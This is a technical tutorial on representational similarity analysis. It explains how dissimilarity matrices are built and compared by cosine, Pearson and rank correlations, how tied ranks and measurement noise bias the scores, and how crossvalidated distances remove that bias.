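# Comparing representational dissimilarity matrices by rank and by whitened cosine, and the identity with linear CKA

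## What is compared: responses, distances and inner products

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a family of methods for comparing how two systems respond to the same set of stimuli. The systems might be a brain region and a layer of an artificial neural network, two networks, or the same brain region in two people. An investigator presents the same pictures or sounds to both systems, computes the distance between each system's responses to every pair of stimuli, and scores how well the two lists of distances agree. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed the method in *Representational similarity analysis* as a way to connect brain measurements, behavior and computational models, and traced its ideas to older work in psychology.

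Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score in machine learning, starts from inner products, whereas RSA usually starts from distances. Many people think RSA and CKA are separate methods. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, attributes this to two research communities that seldom cite each other, but also notes that the usual implementations return different numbers. A little linear algebra, starting from a table of responses, shows where the numbers must agree.

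### From responses to distances

Suppose a system responds to K stimuli, and an investigator records P numbers for each one. These numbers may come from neurons, electrodes, artificial units or voxels (the small cubes of brain tissue that a functional MRI scanner measures). The measurements for all K stimuli form a table X with K rows and P columns. Row i, written $x_i$, is the system's response pattern to stimulus i and a point in P-dimensional space.

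The squared Euclidean distance between two of these points is the sum of squared differences over the P columns:

$$d_{ij} = \sum_{p=1}^{P} (x_{ip} - x_{jp})^2 .$$

A K by K table D of these distances is called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, liken it to a look-up table that shows how different the system's responses to any two stimuli are. The table is symmetric, and its diagonal is zero because each stimulus is at no distance from itself, so only the K(K−1)/2 entries above the diagonal are needed. Stacked in a single column, these entries form the vector d, which has 4,186 entries for 92 images.

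Some papers divide each distance by P to make regions of different sizes comparable, as *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) does. This multiplies every entry of d by the same constant, which doesn't change any of the scores discussed below.

As a running example, suppose systems A and B each have a single unit, and three stimuli produce the responses (1, −1, 0) in A and (1, 1, −2) in B. In A, the first two stimuli are 2 apart, so their squared distance is 4, and the third is midway between them. In B, the first two stimuli produce the same response, and the third is 3 away from both.

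| Pair of stimuli | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 9 |

Thus $d_A = (4, 1, 1)$ and $d_B = (0, 9, 9)$.

Squared Euclidean distance is one choice among several. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists the correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two response patterns, and the Mahalanobis distance, which is the Euclidean distance after rescaling the space to even out the noise. An RDM can also be built without a table of responses, from people's dissimilarity judgments or their reaction times in a discrimination task. Squared Euclidean distances have a special role in what follows because they depend linearly on inner products. Their square roots contain the same information but don't depend linearly on inner products.

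### Why distances make different systems comparable

A network layer may have 512 units and a brain region 160 voxels. Comparing their response tables column by column would require matching units to voxels, and the correct matching is usually unknown. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that establishing it generally takes a separate experimental data set. RDMs avoid the problem because they have one row and one column per stimulus, regardless of the number of units or voxels, and both systems saw the same stimuli.

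Distances do not preserve all the information in the responses. Moving all K points by the same amount leaves every distance unchanged, and so does rotating or reflecting the whole arrangement. No other information is lost. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues, 2015) explains that any two sets of points with the same distances differ only by such rigid movements. It gives the example of a table of train times between five Swiss cities. A standard algorithm turned the times into positions, and after the researchers rotated and scaled the result to line up with a real map, the fit was remarkably good despite the country's lakes and mountains.

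For neural responses, the lost information includes which unit does what. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, add where in the region the neurons sit and whether few or many of them carry a given feature. They leave open whether ignoring all this is an advantage. That depends on the research question. Someone studying what a downstream population could read out may not need this information, but someone studying single-neuron tuning does.

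### Inner products, and the way back

The same geometry has a second description. Average the K response patterns to get the mean response, subtract it from every row of X, and take the inner product of each pair of rows (multiply them entry by entry and add up). The resulting K by K table is the centered Gram matrix G. In matrix notation, let $H = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/K$, where I is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of K ones. Multiplying X by H on the left subtracts the mean response from each row, so

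$$G = H X X^\top H .$$

The diagonal entry $G_{ii}$ is the squared distance between the response to stimulus i and the mean response. An off-diagonal entry $G_{ij}$ is positive when the responses to stimuli i and j deviate from the mean in broadly the same direction, and negative when they deviate in broadly opposite directions.

Getting from G to the distances only takes expanding a square. Subtracting the mean response from both patterns does not alter their difference, so

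$$d_{ij} = G_{ii} + G_{jj} - 2G_{ij} .$$

The reverse direction is less obvious, because each distance mixes three entries of G. *Six mathematical gems from the history of Distance Geometry* (2015) contains an elementary route that uses nothing but averages. Fix j and average the equation above over all i. The centered responses sum to zero, so the term with $G_{ij}$ disappears, and the average of row j of D is $G_{jj}$ plus a constant T, the mean of G's diagonal. Averaging once more, over j, gives 2T for the grand mean of D. Each diagonal entry of G is therefore a row mean of D minus half the grand mean. Putting these back into the equation gives

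$$G_{ij} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{ij} - \bar{d}_{i} - \bar{d}_{j} + \bar{d}\right),$$

where $\bar{d}_i$ is the mean of row i of D, zero diagonal included, and $\bar{d}$ is the grand mean. Written for the whole table at once, this is

$$G = -\tfrac{1}{2} H D H .$$

Multiplying by H on both sides is called double centering because it makes each row and each column sum to zero. It was a standard tool in psychometrics long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Torgerson's multidimensional scaling of 1952 depends on it, and it is the first step of the algorithm that produced the Swiss map.

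System A can serve as a check. The rows of its D are (0, 4, 1), (4, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), with means 5/3, 5/3 and 2/3 and a grand mean of 4/3. For the first two stimuli the formula gives −½(4 − 5/3 − 5/3 + 4/3) = −1. The responses of A already average to zero, so the entry should equal the product of 1 and −1, and it does. The complete matrices are

$$G_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -2 \\ 1 & 1 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

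Squared distances and centered inner products carry the same information. *A Remark on the Manhattan Distance Matrix of a Rectangular Grid* (2012) states that the conversions between them are mutually inverse. The two matrices also have the same number of free entries, K(K−1)/2, because the distance matrix is symmetric with a zero diagonal and the inner-product matrix is symmetric with rows that sum to zero.

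The word "centered" matters in that claim because inner products taken without subtracting the mean response also depend on how far each pattern lies from the origin, for instance from a brain region's resting baseline. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte note that distances lose this information. Given D alone, one can choose all K diagonal entries of an inner-product matrix freely and still find off-diagonal entries that reproduce the distances. Double centering picks one of these matrices by placing the origin at the mean response. In *Universal optimality of the double-centred matrix under unitarily invariant norms*, de las Heras Santos, Falcó and Muñoz Almaraz (2026) proved that this matrix is also the smallest. It is the only minimizer when size is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and it is a minimizer under every other measure of size that depends only on a matrix's singular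 values. Neither their proof nor the algebra for converting between distances and inner products requires the entries of D to be Euclidean distances.

The conversion from d to G is linear and reversible, but it stretches some directions more than others, which changes angles. The angle between two RDM vectors can therefore differ from the angle between the corresponding Gram matrices, so the two comparisons can give different scores even though d and G contain the same information.

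### Two ways to score a pair of RDMs

An RDM comparator is any formula that turns two RDMs into one similarity score. The simplest treats each d as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

$$\cos(d_A, d_B) = \frac{d_A^\top d_B}{\lVert d_A\rVert \, \lVert d_B\rVert} .$$

The score is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. Squared distances are never negative, so the plain cosine of two such lists cannot drop below zero.

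The Pearson correlation applies the same formula after subtracting the mean of $d_A$ from every entry of $d_A$, and likewise for $d_B$. The score can then go down to −1. This subtraction differs from the centering in the last section, which subtracts the mean response and leaves all distances unchanged. Subtracting the mean distance shifts every entry by the same amount, so the position of zero is lost.

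Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte describe the difference in terms of regression. The cosine measures how well a straight line through the origin predicts one list from the other, while the Pearson correlation allows the line to have any intercept.

The vector d contains only the distinct entries. Using the full K by K tables instead would leave the cosine unchanged, since each distance is just counted twice, but would change the Pearson correlation, because the zeros on the diagonal would enter the mean.

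### What a model has to predict

Choosing between these scores requires deciding which numerical properties of an RDM are meaningful. The usual vocabulary comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which classifies scales by the transformations that preserve the information in their values. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, any increasing function is allowed because only the order matters. An interval scale allows multiplication by a positive constant and addition of a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Differences in temperature are therefore meaningful on these scales, but ratios such as "twice as warm" are not. Ratio scales, such as length, have a true zero and allow only multiplication by a positive constant. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates the rule that accompanies this classification, which is to use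 only statistics that stay the same under the allowed transformations.

Applied to RDMs, the rule pairs each kind of prediction with a comparator:

| Scale | Permitted change to the distances | What the model commits itself to | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | which pairs are farther apart than which | rank correlation |
| Interval | $ad + b$, with $a > 0$ | how differences between distances compare | Pearson correlation |
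| Ratio | $ad$, with $a > 0$ | how many times larger one distance is than another, and which are zero | plain cosine |

Every comparator in the table is unaffected by scaling all the distances by a common factor. This is because the model's units are arbitrary, and the overall size of the brain distances varies from person to person with physiological responsiveness, noise and head movement.

Where to start in the table is a matter of judgment. Nili and colleagues preferred ranks because an fMRI signal may reflect the underlying neural distances nonlinearly. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte call ranks the most cautious option but warn that using them reduces sensitivity to some real differences between models. Stevens's scheme is itself disputed. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who apply it have never dealt with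 statisticians' original objections, and Stevens himself conceded that breaking his rules often gives useful results. For RDMs, it is probably best to read the table as a list of the assumptions that come with each score.

The running example can show how Pearson correlation and cosine treat the zero point of the distances. Adding 3 to each of A's distances gives (7, 4, 4). This leaves the Pearson correlation with B unchanged but raises the cosine from 0.33 to about 0.63. If the zero point of A's distances is arbitrary, that increase is an artifact. But if zero means that the system does not distinguish the two stimuli, the original and shifted distances describe different geometries, and a score should reflect that difference.

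### Two scores for the same three stimuli

For the original lists, the products of matching entries are 0, 9 and 9, which sum to 18. The arrows have lengths √18 and √162, whose product is 54. The plain cosine is therefore 18/54, or 1/3.

To compute the Pearson correlation, we subtract the mean of 2 from A's list and the mean of 6 from B's, which leaves (2, −1, −1) and (−6, 3, 3). The second list is −3 times the first, so the correlation is −1. The value is this extreme partly because the example is so small. The pairs 1–3 and 2–3 tie in both systems, and two lists of three entries with the same tie can only correlate at 1 or −1. The sign is negative because the pair that A separates most, 1–2, is the pair that B does not separate at all.

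One score thus indicates modest agreement and the other perfect opposition. Comparing the responses directly suggests a third answer. Multiplying them stimulus by stimulus and adding the products gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the unit in A and the unit in B are uncorrelated across the three stimuli. Why do two reasonable scores, computed from the same six distances, differ so much and fall on opposite sides of zero?

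## Rank correlations, 2008 to 2023: Spearman, Kendall's tau-a and rho-a

The cosine and the Pearson correlation disagree about systems A and B because only the cosine depends on the average distances. A's three distances average 2 and B's average 6, so the averages add 3 × 2 × 6 = 36 to the numerator of the cosine, and the deviations from them add −18. The total is positive, so the cosine is too, but the Pearson correlation uses only the deviations and is negative. Many RSA studies compare only the order of the distances, so they don't have to decide whether zero is meaningful.

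### Why investigators trusted only the order

Kriegeskorte and colleagues wanted to compare distances from sources as different as fMRI, single-cell recordings and computational models. These distances have unrelated units, and there is little reason to expect them to be linearly related. A model of visual cortex usually specifies how its units respond to an image but not how neural activity changes blood oxygenation, which fMRI measures. If the measured distances level off as the neural distances grow, a straight line will fit poorly even if the model is correct. Nili and colleagues therefore recommended using a model's RDM to predict only the rank order of the distances, unless the investigator is confident that the model also captures the measurement process.

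Ranking replaces the smallest of the n = K(K−1)/2 distances by 1, the next by 2, and so on up to n. Equal distances share the average of the positions they occupy. Applying an increasing function to every distance doesn't change the ranks, so Euclidean and squared Euclidean distances get the same score. In the running example, taking square roots turns the lists into (2, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 3), which raises the plain cosine from 0.33 to 0.58 but leaves the ranks unchanged. Adding a constant to every distance doesn't change the ranks either, and in the simplest case measurement noise adds only a constant on average.

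This protection has a condition that is easy to overlook: the same increasing function must apply to every pair of stimuli. Some measurements distort certain pairs more than others. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, worked out the distances to expect when each voxel adds up the activity of many neurons with random weights. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between two stimuli in the response of neuron i, and let the weights w be independent draws from a single distribution. The squared distance per voxel is then, on average,

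$$\mathrm{Var}(w)\sum_i \delta_i^2 \;+\; \bar{w}^2\Big(\sum_i \delta_i\Big)^2 .$$

The sum of squares is the neural distance. The squared sum is the difference in total activity, and it can be large for one pair of stimuli and zero for another.

For example, two neurons might be measured with weights that have mean 1 and variance 1. If one pair of stimuli differs by (2, 2) and another by (3, −3), their neural distances are 8 and 18, but the expected measured distances are 8 + 16 = 24 and 18 + 0 = 18. The order reverses, so a correct model of the neurons would score lower under any rank correlation. In such cases the investigator needs to model the measurement itself. Schütt and colleagues suggest including, for example, a parameter for how widely each voxel averages.

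### The price in ratios and zeros

Ranks also discard differences in the size of distances, which a model may predict correctly or incorrectly. A's list (4, 1, 1) has the same ranks as (1.01, 1, 1), although the first describes three evenly spaced stimuli on a line and the second an almost equilateral triangle. B's list (0, 9, 9) has the same ranks as (8, 9, 9), although nothing downstream of B could tell the first two stimuli apart, and in a system with distances (8, 9, 9) they are almost as distinct as any other pair. A theory that correctly predicts which stimuli a brain region confuses would not get a higher rank correlation for capturing this difference.

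Ranking also spaces the entries evenly, so neighbors in the list end up one rank apart whether the gap between their distances is tiny or wide. Where many true distances are nearly equal, noise largely determines their order in the data, yet that order counts as much as the rest of the ranking. This matters most when a model predicts that those distances are exactly equal.

### One formula behind the coefficients

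Several rank correlations are in use, and they differ mainly in how they treat equal values. A formula that Kendall published in 1944 makes the differences easy to see. Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Advanced topics in RSA*, a set of workshop slides, uses it to introduce the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients together. Let u and v be two entries of an RDM vector, each belonging to a pair of stimuli. Let $a_{uv}$ be a number that describes how the first RDM orders u and v, and $b_{uv}$ the same for the second RDM. The general coefficient is

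$$\Gamma = \frac{\sum_{u<v} a_{uv}\, b_{uv}}{\sqrt{\sum_{u<v} a_{uv}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{u<v} b_{uv}^2}} .$$

If $a_{uv}$ is the difference between the two distances, Γ is the Pearson correlation. If it is the difference between their ranks, Γ is Spearman's coefficient. If it is only the sign of the difference (+1, −1, or 0 for a tie), Γ is Kendall's tau-b.

Kendall's tau-a has the same numerator as tau-b, the number of comparisons on which the two RDMs agree minus the number on which they disagree. Its denominator is always n(n−1)/2, the number of all comparisons. The two coefficients are equal when there are no ties. Ties make some of the $a_{uv}$ zero, which shrinks the denominator of tau-b but not that of tau-a. Nili and colleagues warn that Matlab's own function for Kendall's correlation computes tau-b, so their toolbox includes a separate function for tau-a.

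Rho-a is the average Spearman correlation over all ways of breaking the ties. Like tau-a, it has a denominator that ties do not shrink, unlike Spearman's coefficient and tau-b.

### How ties can favor the cruder model

Measured distances almost never tie, but many models predict ties. A category model, for example, might predict one small distance for all pairs within a category and one large distance for all pairs across categories. Suppose an experiment uses two faces and two houses, which gives six pairs. In the data, the two within-category distances are the smallest. A detailed model also predicts this, but the order it predicts for the other four pairs is only partly correct.

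| Pair | Data | Category model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| face 1, face 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| house 1, house 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| face 1, house 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| face 1, house 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| face 2, house 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| face 2, house 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |

Six distances allow 15 comparisons of one distance with another. Eight of these compare a within-category distance with an across-category one, and both models get all eight right. The category model predicts nothing about the order of the other seven. The detailed model gets four of them right and three wrong, which is slightly better than guessing. The coefficients disagree about which model is better:

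| Coefficient | Category model | Detailed model | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.83 | 0.77 | category |
| tau-b | 0.73 | 0.60 | category |
| tau-a | 0.53 | 0.60 | detailed |
| rho-a | 0.69 | 0.77 | detailed |

Counting signs, the category model's numerator is 8 and the detailed model's is 12 − 3 = 9. Tau-a divides both by 15. Tau-b also divides the detailed model's 9 by 15, but it divides the category model's 8 by only √(8 × 15), or about 10.95, because seven of that model's signs are zero. Tau-b therefore reduces the penalty for the comparisons the category model leaves out, but not for those the detailed model gets wrong.

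Using ranks instead of signs, we can calculate how accurate the extra detail must be for the detailed model to score higher than the simplified one. We subtract the average rank of each group, within-category or across-category, from the ranks in that group, then correlate the remainders in the data with those in the detailed model. The correlation is 0.27, where guessing would average 0 and a perfect order would give 1. The detailed model scores higher under rho-a if this correlation is above 0, but under Spearman's coefficient only if it is above about 0.45. Noise lowers a model's agreement with the data, so even the model that generated the data can fall below that threshold and score worse than a simplified version of itself.

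Tau-a and rho-a remove this advantage, but they don't favor simpler models. Schütt and colleagues note that tau-a does not, in expectation, favor tied predictions over random orderings of the same entries. Suppose the true distances take only two values. The order of the measured distances within each group is then pure noise, and a model that adds arbitrary detail to the correct categories will beat the plain category model about half the time. Averaged over many subjects, the two models score the same, so an investigator who prefers the simpler one needs a reason other than its score.

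Fixed denominators also lower the highest score that a model with ties can reach. The data confirm every prediction of the category model above, but its rho-a is 0.69, the most it could score against any untied data. If a model predicts a small distance for a fraction p of the pairs and a large one for the rest, its maximum rho-a in a large RDM is about 3p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.75. A category model may therefore score well below 1 because of its ties as well as its errors.

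### The supplementary simulation

Nili and colleagues showed how the choice of coefficient can change a study's conclusion. They mixed an RDM for 92 images, measured in human inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, with the RDM of a category model, and treated the result as the true RDM. To simulate 12 subjects, they placed 92 points in a 100-dimensional space so that the distances between the points matched this RDM, then added random noise to the points. The candidates for explaining the simulated data included the true RDM, several category models, computational models of vision, and RDMs from other brain measurements. They averaged each candidate's correlations with the 12 subjects' RDMs and compared the candidates with signed-rank tests across subjects.

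With tau-a, the true model scored significantly higher than every other candidate. It was also the only one to reach the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that noise allows. With Spearman's coefficient, two category models scored significantly higher than the true model. All three fell within the ceiling range, so checking scores against the ceiling would not have exposed the error. Someone who did not know the true model would have concluded that a few categories fully explained the region's responses, as far as the data could show. Spearman's coefficient also favored category models in real recordings of IT cortex from four people, where the true model is unknown.

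The truth in this simulation contained a category RDM by construction, which favored the error. Kriegeskorte's slides add a simulation that varies the amount of noise. It compares a true model with a simplified "step" model that predicts ties wherever the comparison is hard, and plots how often each coefficient gives the true model the higher score. Tau-a did so more often than Pearson's, Spearman's, tau-b or tau-c (another variant that corrects for ties). Pearson's coefficient shares the problem because two equal predicted distances also add nothing to its denominator, so giving up ranks would not have solved it.

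### A formula for rho-a

Tau-a solves the problem of ties but is slow to compute. An RDM of 92 images has 4,186 distances, so comparing two such RDMs by direct count takes nearly 8.8 million comparisons, and significance tests repeat this thousands of times. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, used tau-a to compare 37 model representations with IT cortex and tested each correlation against 10,000 random relabelings of the stimuli. For 92 images, a direct count would take about 88 billion comparisons per model.

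Schütt and colleagues proposed rho-a as a faster alternative, and they credit the coefficient to Kendall's 1948 book on rank correlation. Rho-a is defined as the average result over random ways of breaking the ties, but an exact formula gives this average without repeated random tie-breaking.

Let $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ be the two lists of ranks after random tie-breaking. Each is then some arrangement of the numbers 1 to n, with mean m = (n+1)/2. The sum of squared deviations from the mean is the same for every arrangement:

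$$\sum_{u=1}^{n} (\tilde{x}_u - m)^2 = \frac{n^3 - n}{12} .$$

The Spearman correlation of $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ therefore has a constant denominator, and averaging it only requires averaging the numerator. The ties in one list are broken independently of those in the other, so the average of each product is the product of the averages. A distance that shares its value with others is equally likely to end up in any of the positions they occupy, which makes its average position simply the tied rank that Spearman's coefficient already uses. Writing $\bar{x}_u$ and $\bar{y}_u$ for these tied ranks gives

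$$\rho_a = \frac{12}{n^3 - n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} (\bar{x}_u - m)(\bar{y}_u - m) = \frac{12\,\bar{x}^\top \bar{y}}{n^3 - n} - \frac{3(n+1)}{n-1} .$$

The formula requires no random draws. For the category model, dividing the sum of products, 12, by $(n^3-n)/12 = 17.5$ gives the 0.69 in the table. Spearman's coefficient divides the same 12 by √(12 × 17.5) instead.

For 92 images, the calculation sorts two lists of 4,186 numbers and takes one inner product. Relabeling the stimuli only reorders the ranks, so a randomization test doesn't need to sort again.

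Schütt and colleagues also tested whether the choice of rank correlation affects how well an investigator can tell models apart. They simulated experiments with 10 subjects, 40 stimuli and 2 repetitions, using the layers of a deep neural network as the competing models. The rank correlations performed about equally well, which is probably to be expected because the distances in network layers seldom tie exactly. They recommend rho-a for its speed and simple noise ceiling, although some scores that use the distances' numerical values were more sensitive in the same work.

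### The running example in ranks

The ranks of A's distances are (3, 1.5, 1.5) and those of B's are (1, 2.5, 2.5). Subtracting the mean of 2 leaves (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5, 0.5). The second is the negative of the first, so Spearman's coefficient is −1, the same as the Pearson correlation. Rho-a divides the sum of their products, −1.5, by (27 − 3)/12 = 2, which gives −0.75.

Tau-a involves three comparisons between distances. The distance between stimuli 1 and 2 is larger than both of the others in A and smaller than both in B, so the two systems disagree on two comparisons. The third is a tie in both systems and contributes zero. Tau-a is therefore −2/3.

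The *Comparing RDMs* page in the documentation of rsatoolbox, a Python toolbox for RSA, describes Spearman's coefficient as higher for predictions with tied ranks. More precisely, the correction for ties moves the score away from zero, so a negative score becomes more negative, here going from −0.75 to −1. Because of the ties, A scores only 0.75 under rho-a and 2/3 under tau-a against its own distances, rather than 1.

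All these scores are negative, so they agree in sign with the Pearson correlation rather than the cosine. This is necessarily so, because ranks contain no information about zero. Ranks also cannot recover the zero correlation between the two units' responses, which depends on the sizes of the distances as well as their order. Ranking is nonlinear and breaks the exact link between distances and inner products that the identity with linear CKA depends on.

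### The best score that noise allows

Even the true model would not score 1 against noisy data, so investigators estimate a noise ceiling, the average correlation that the true model would achieve. Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for it. The upper bound is the highest average correlation that any single RDM can achieve with the subjects' RDMs. The RDM that achieves it fits the noise as well as the signal. The lower bound is the average correlation between each subject's RDM and the average RDM of the other subjects. It tends to underestimate the ceiling because an average over few subjects is still noisy.

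The upper bound is hard to compute for tau-a because it requires a search over all possible orders of the distances. If each subject's RDM is treated as a ballot that ranks n candidates, maximizing the average tau-a means finding the ranking that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairwise comparisons. Schütt and colleagues point out that this is the Kemeny–Young method of counting votes, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in n. The earlier toolbox started from the average of the subjects' ranks and improved it step by step. Such a search can stop before it finds the best order, in which case the computed upper bound is too low.

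With rho-a the best order follows from the formula. The coefficient is linear in each list of ranks, so averaging it over subjects is the same as averaging the subjects' ranks first:

$$\text{average } \rho_a = \frac{12}{n^3-n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} (\bar{x}_u - m)(\bar{r}_u - m),$$

where $\bar{r}_u$ is the average rank of distance u across subjects. A sum of products like this is largest when the biggest numbers in one list multiply the biggest in the other. The best RDM is therefore the one that puts the distances in the order of their average ranks. One average and one sort give the exact maximum.

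Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used a ceiling to judge how well the layers of a deep network trained to classify images matched human IT cortex. The match improved toward the later layers, and layers 6 and 7 came close to the ceiling without reaching it. The model reached the ceiling after the researchers recombined the network's features to emphasize divisions such as animate and inanimate. They could not estimate a ceiling for monkeys because they had data from only two animals.

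### Rank comparison in use

The rsatoolbox documentation now recommends rho-a for rank comparisons and keeps tau-a mainly for comparison with older results. Spearman's coefficient is still used, but the usual argument for it supports using ranks in general and doesn't cover how the coefficient handles ties.

The 2018 fMRI study *Time-dependent memory transformation along the hippocampal anterior–posterior axis* compared brain RDMs from 48 participants with two category models. One model separated old pictures from related and new ones, and the other separated old and related pictures from new ones. The researchers chose Spearman's coefficient because they could not assume a direct linear match between the RDMs. Neither model contained the kind of detail that Spearman's coefficient penalizes, but the coefficient can still favor one category model over another. In a large RDM without ties in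 the data, it is about 1.15 times rho-a for a model that singles out half of the pairs, and about 1.92 times rho-a for a model that singles out a tenth. Comparing two such models is safe only if both tie their pairs in similar proportions.

*Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* (2026) used Spearman's coefficient for much the same reason, because it does not assume a linear relationship. The study tested whether locations far apart on a screen also evoke dissimilar neural responses. It measured neural dissimilarity as one minus a correlation, which cannot exceed 2, and physical dissimilarity as the distance between screen coordinates, which has no such limit. With scales this different, the case for ranks is strong.

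Ties could arise here too, for instance if the locations were evenly spaced, but they would not affect the study's significance test. The investigators shuffled the location labels 1,000 times and checked whether the observed correlation exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones. Shuffling rearranges the entries of an RDM without changing how many are tied, so Spearman's coefficient and rho-a differ by the same factor in every shuffle and give the same p-value.

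## 2014 to 2021: Noise bias, crossvalidated distances and the zero point

The Pearson and rank correlations ignore a constant added to every distance, which is useful for brain data because noise makes every measured distance larger on average. Suppose a brain region responds identically to two pictures. The true distance is zero, but each measured response contains its own noise, so the two measurements differ. Computing the distance squares these differences, which makes them positive, so they can't cancel out.

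### How much the noise adds

Suppose an experiment presents every stimulus M times. Let δ be the vector of true response differences between two stimuli, with one entry for each of the P channels. In repetition m, the measured difference is $\hat\delta_m = \delta + \varepsilon_m$. The noise $\varepsilon_m$ has mean zero and variance ξ in each channel, and is independent across repetitions. With distances divided by P, the true distance is $d = \delta^\top\delta/P$.

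The usual estimate averages the M observed differences and then squares the result. Multiplying out the square gives a product for every combination of two repetitions, including each repetition with itself:

$$\hat d = \frac{1}{M^2 P}\sum_{m}\sum_{n} \hat\delta_m^\top \hat\delta_n .$$

When m and n are different repetitions, the product divided by P averages to d, because their noise is independent. When m = n, the noise multiplies itself, which adds ξ on average. This happens in M of the M² products, so

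$$E(\hat d) = d + \frac{\xi}{M} .$$

If each response has noise of variance 1, independent between the two stimuli, then ξ = 2. With two repetitions, identical responses appear 1 apart on average. More repetitions reduce this bias, but more voxels do not.

For system B, the same noise would change the expected distances from (0, 9, 9) to (1, 10, 10). The ranks and the Pearson correlation with A stay the same, but the plain cosine rises from 0.33 to 0.40. The effect is greatest when there is no signal, which makes all the expected distances equal. If a model has two categories of two stimuli each and predicts distances of 1 within categories and 2 between them, its cosine with these equal distances is 0.96. Combining ordinary distances with the plain cosine can therefore make a region that carries no information look like an excellent match.

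### When the inflation differs between pairs

Correlations remove the bias only if it is the same for every pair. For stimuli i and j,

$$\xi_{ij} = v_i + v_j - 2c_{ij},$$

where $v_i$ is the noise variance of the response to stimulus i and $c_{ij}$ is the covariance between the noise in the two responses. If an investigator discards error trials for one stimulus, its average response becomes noisier and all its distances grow. If two stimuli regularly follow each other and share some noise, the distance between them shrinks.

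Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) found severe noise bias in fMRI data from the orbitofrontal cortex in *Representational structure or task structure?*. Participants performed a decision task whose rules determined which of 16 conditions could follow which. A standard RSA sorted the 16 response patterns into three groups that matched these rules, as if the region represented the structure of the task. The researchers then repeated the analysis with random numbers in place of the brain data, keeping the timing of the task. The resulting similarities explained 84% of the variance in the similarities from the real data (standard deviation 12 percentage points).

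The grouping arose because fMRI measures slow changes in blood oxygenation. The response to one event typically lasts more than 12 seconds, so responses to successive events overlap. A regression must divide the overlapping signal between the conditions, and its errors are correlated for conditions that often occur close together. Skipping the regression doesn't solve the problem, because fMRI noise also changes slowly. Cai and colleagues applied the task's event times to scans of people at rest, took the raw activity six seconds after each imaginary event, and again found structure. A bias calculated from the task's timing and the noise in other people's resting scans explained about half of the variance in that structure.

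Most of these analyses used correlations between response patterns, but Cai and colleagues derived a bias of the same form for Euclidean distance. They also pointed out that a bias that differs between entries can change their rank order, so rank correlations don't protect against it. They did not conclude that earlier RSA results were generally wrong. The risk is greatest where the signal is weak and the order of conditions is poorly balanced. Randomizing the order separately for each run and participant helps, but tasks that involve learning or a fixed sequence of decisions often don't allow it.

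### Multiplying only different repetitions

The bias comes entirely from the products in which a repetition multiplies itself. Leaving these out gives the crossvalidated distance:

$$\tilde d = \frac{1}{M(M-1)P}\sum_{m}\sum_{n\neq m} \hat\delta_m^\top \hat\delta_n .$$

Each remaining product has expected value d after division by P, so $E(\tilde d) = d$. The noise must have mean zero and be independent between repetitions. It doesn't have to be normally distributed, equal for all stimuli, or independent between stimuli within a repetition. In fMRI, the repetitions are usually separate scanner runs, because noise within a run is correlated over time.

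A crossvalidated distance can be negative. If a single voxel's difference is 3 in one repetition and −1 in the other, the ordinary distance is 1 and the crossvalidated distance is −3. A true squared distance is never negative, but an estimate that averages zero when the true distance is zero must sometimes fall below zero. Replacing negative values with zero would bring back a positive bias. Schütt and colleagues use "dissimilarity" partly to include such estimates, which are not distances in the mathematical sense.

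Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, give an equivalent formula that makes the negative values easier to understand. Let x and y be the responses to two stimuli, and let A and B be two halves of the data. With d(·,·) as the ordinary squared distance,

$$\tilde d = \frac{d(x_A, y_B) + d(x_B, y_A)}{2} - \frac{d(x_A, x_B) + d(y_A, y_B)}{2} .$$

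The second fraction measures the distance between two responses to the same stimulus, which is due to noise alone. The crossvalidated distance is negative when this distance exceeds the distance between responses to different stimuli.

The 2014 toolbox by Nili and colleagues includes a related measure, the linear-discriminant t value. To compute it, an investigator finds the direction that best separates two stimuli in one half of the data, then tests how well they separate along that direction in the other half. When the true distance is zero, the values are distributed symmetrically around zero, so the investigator can test directly whether each pair of stimuli differs.

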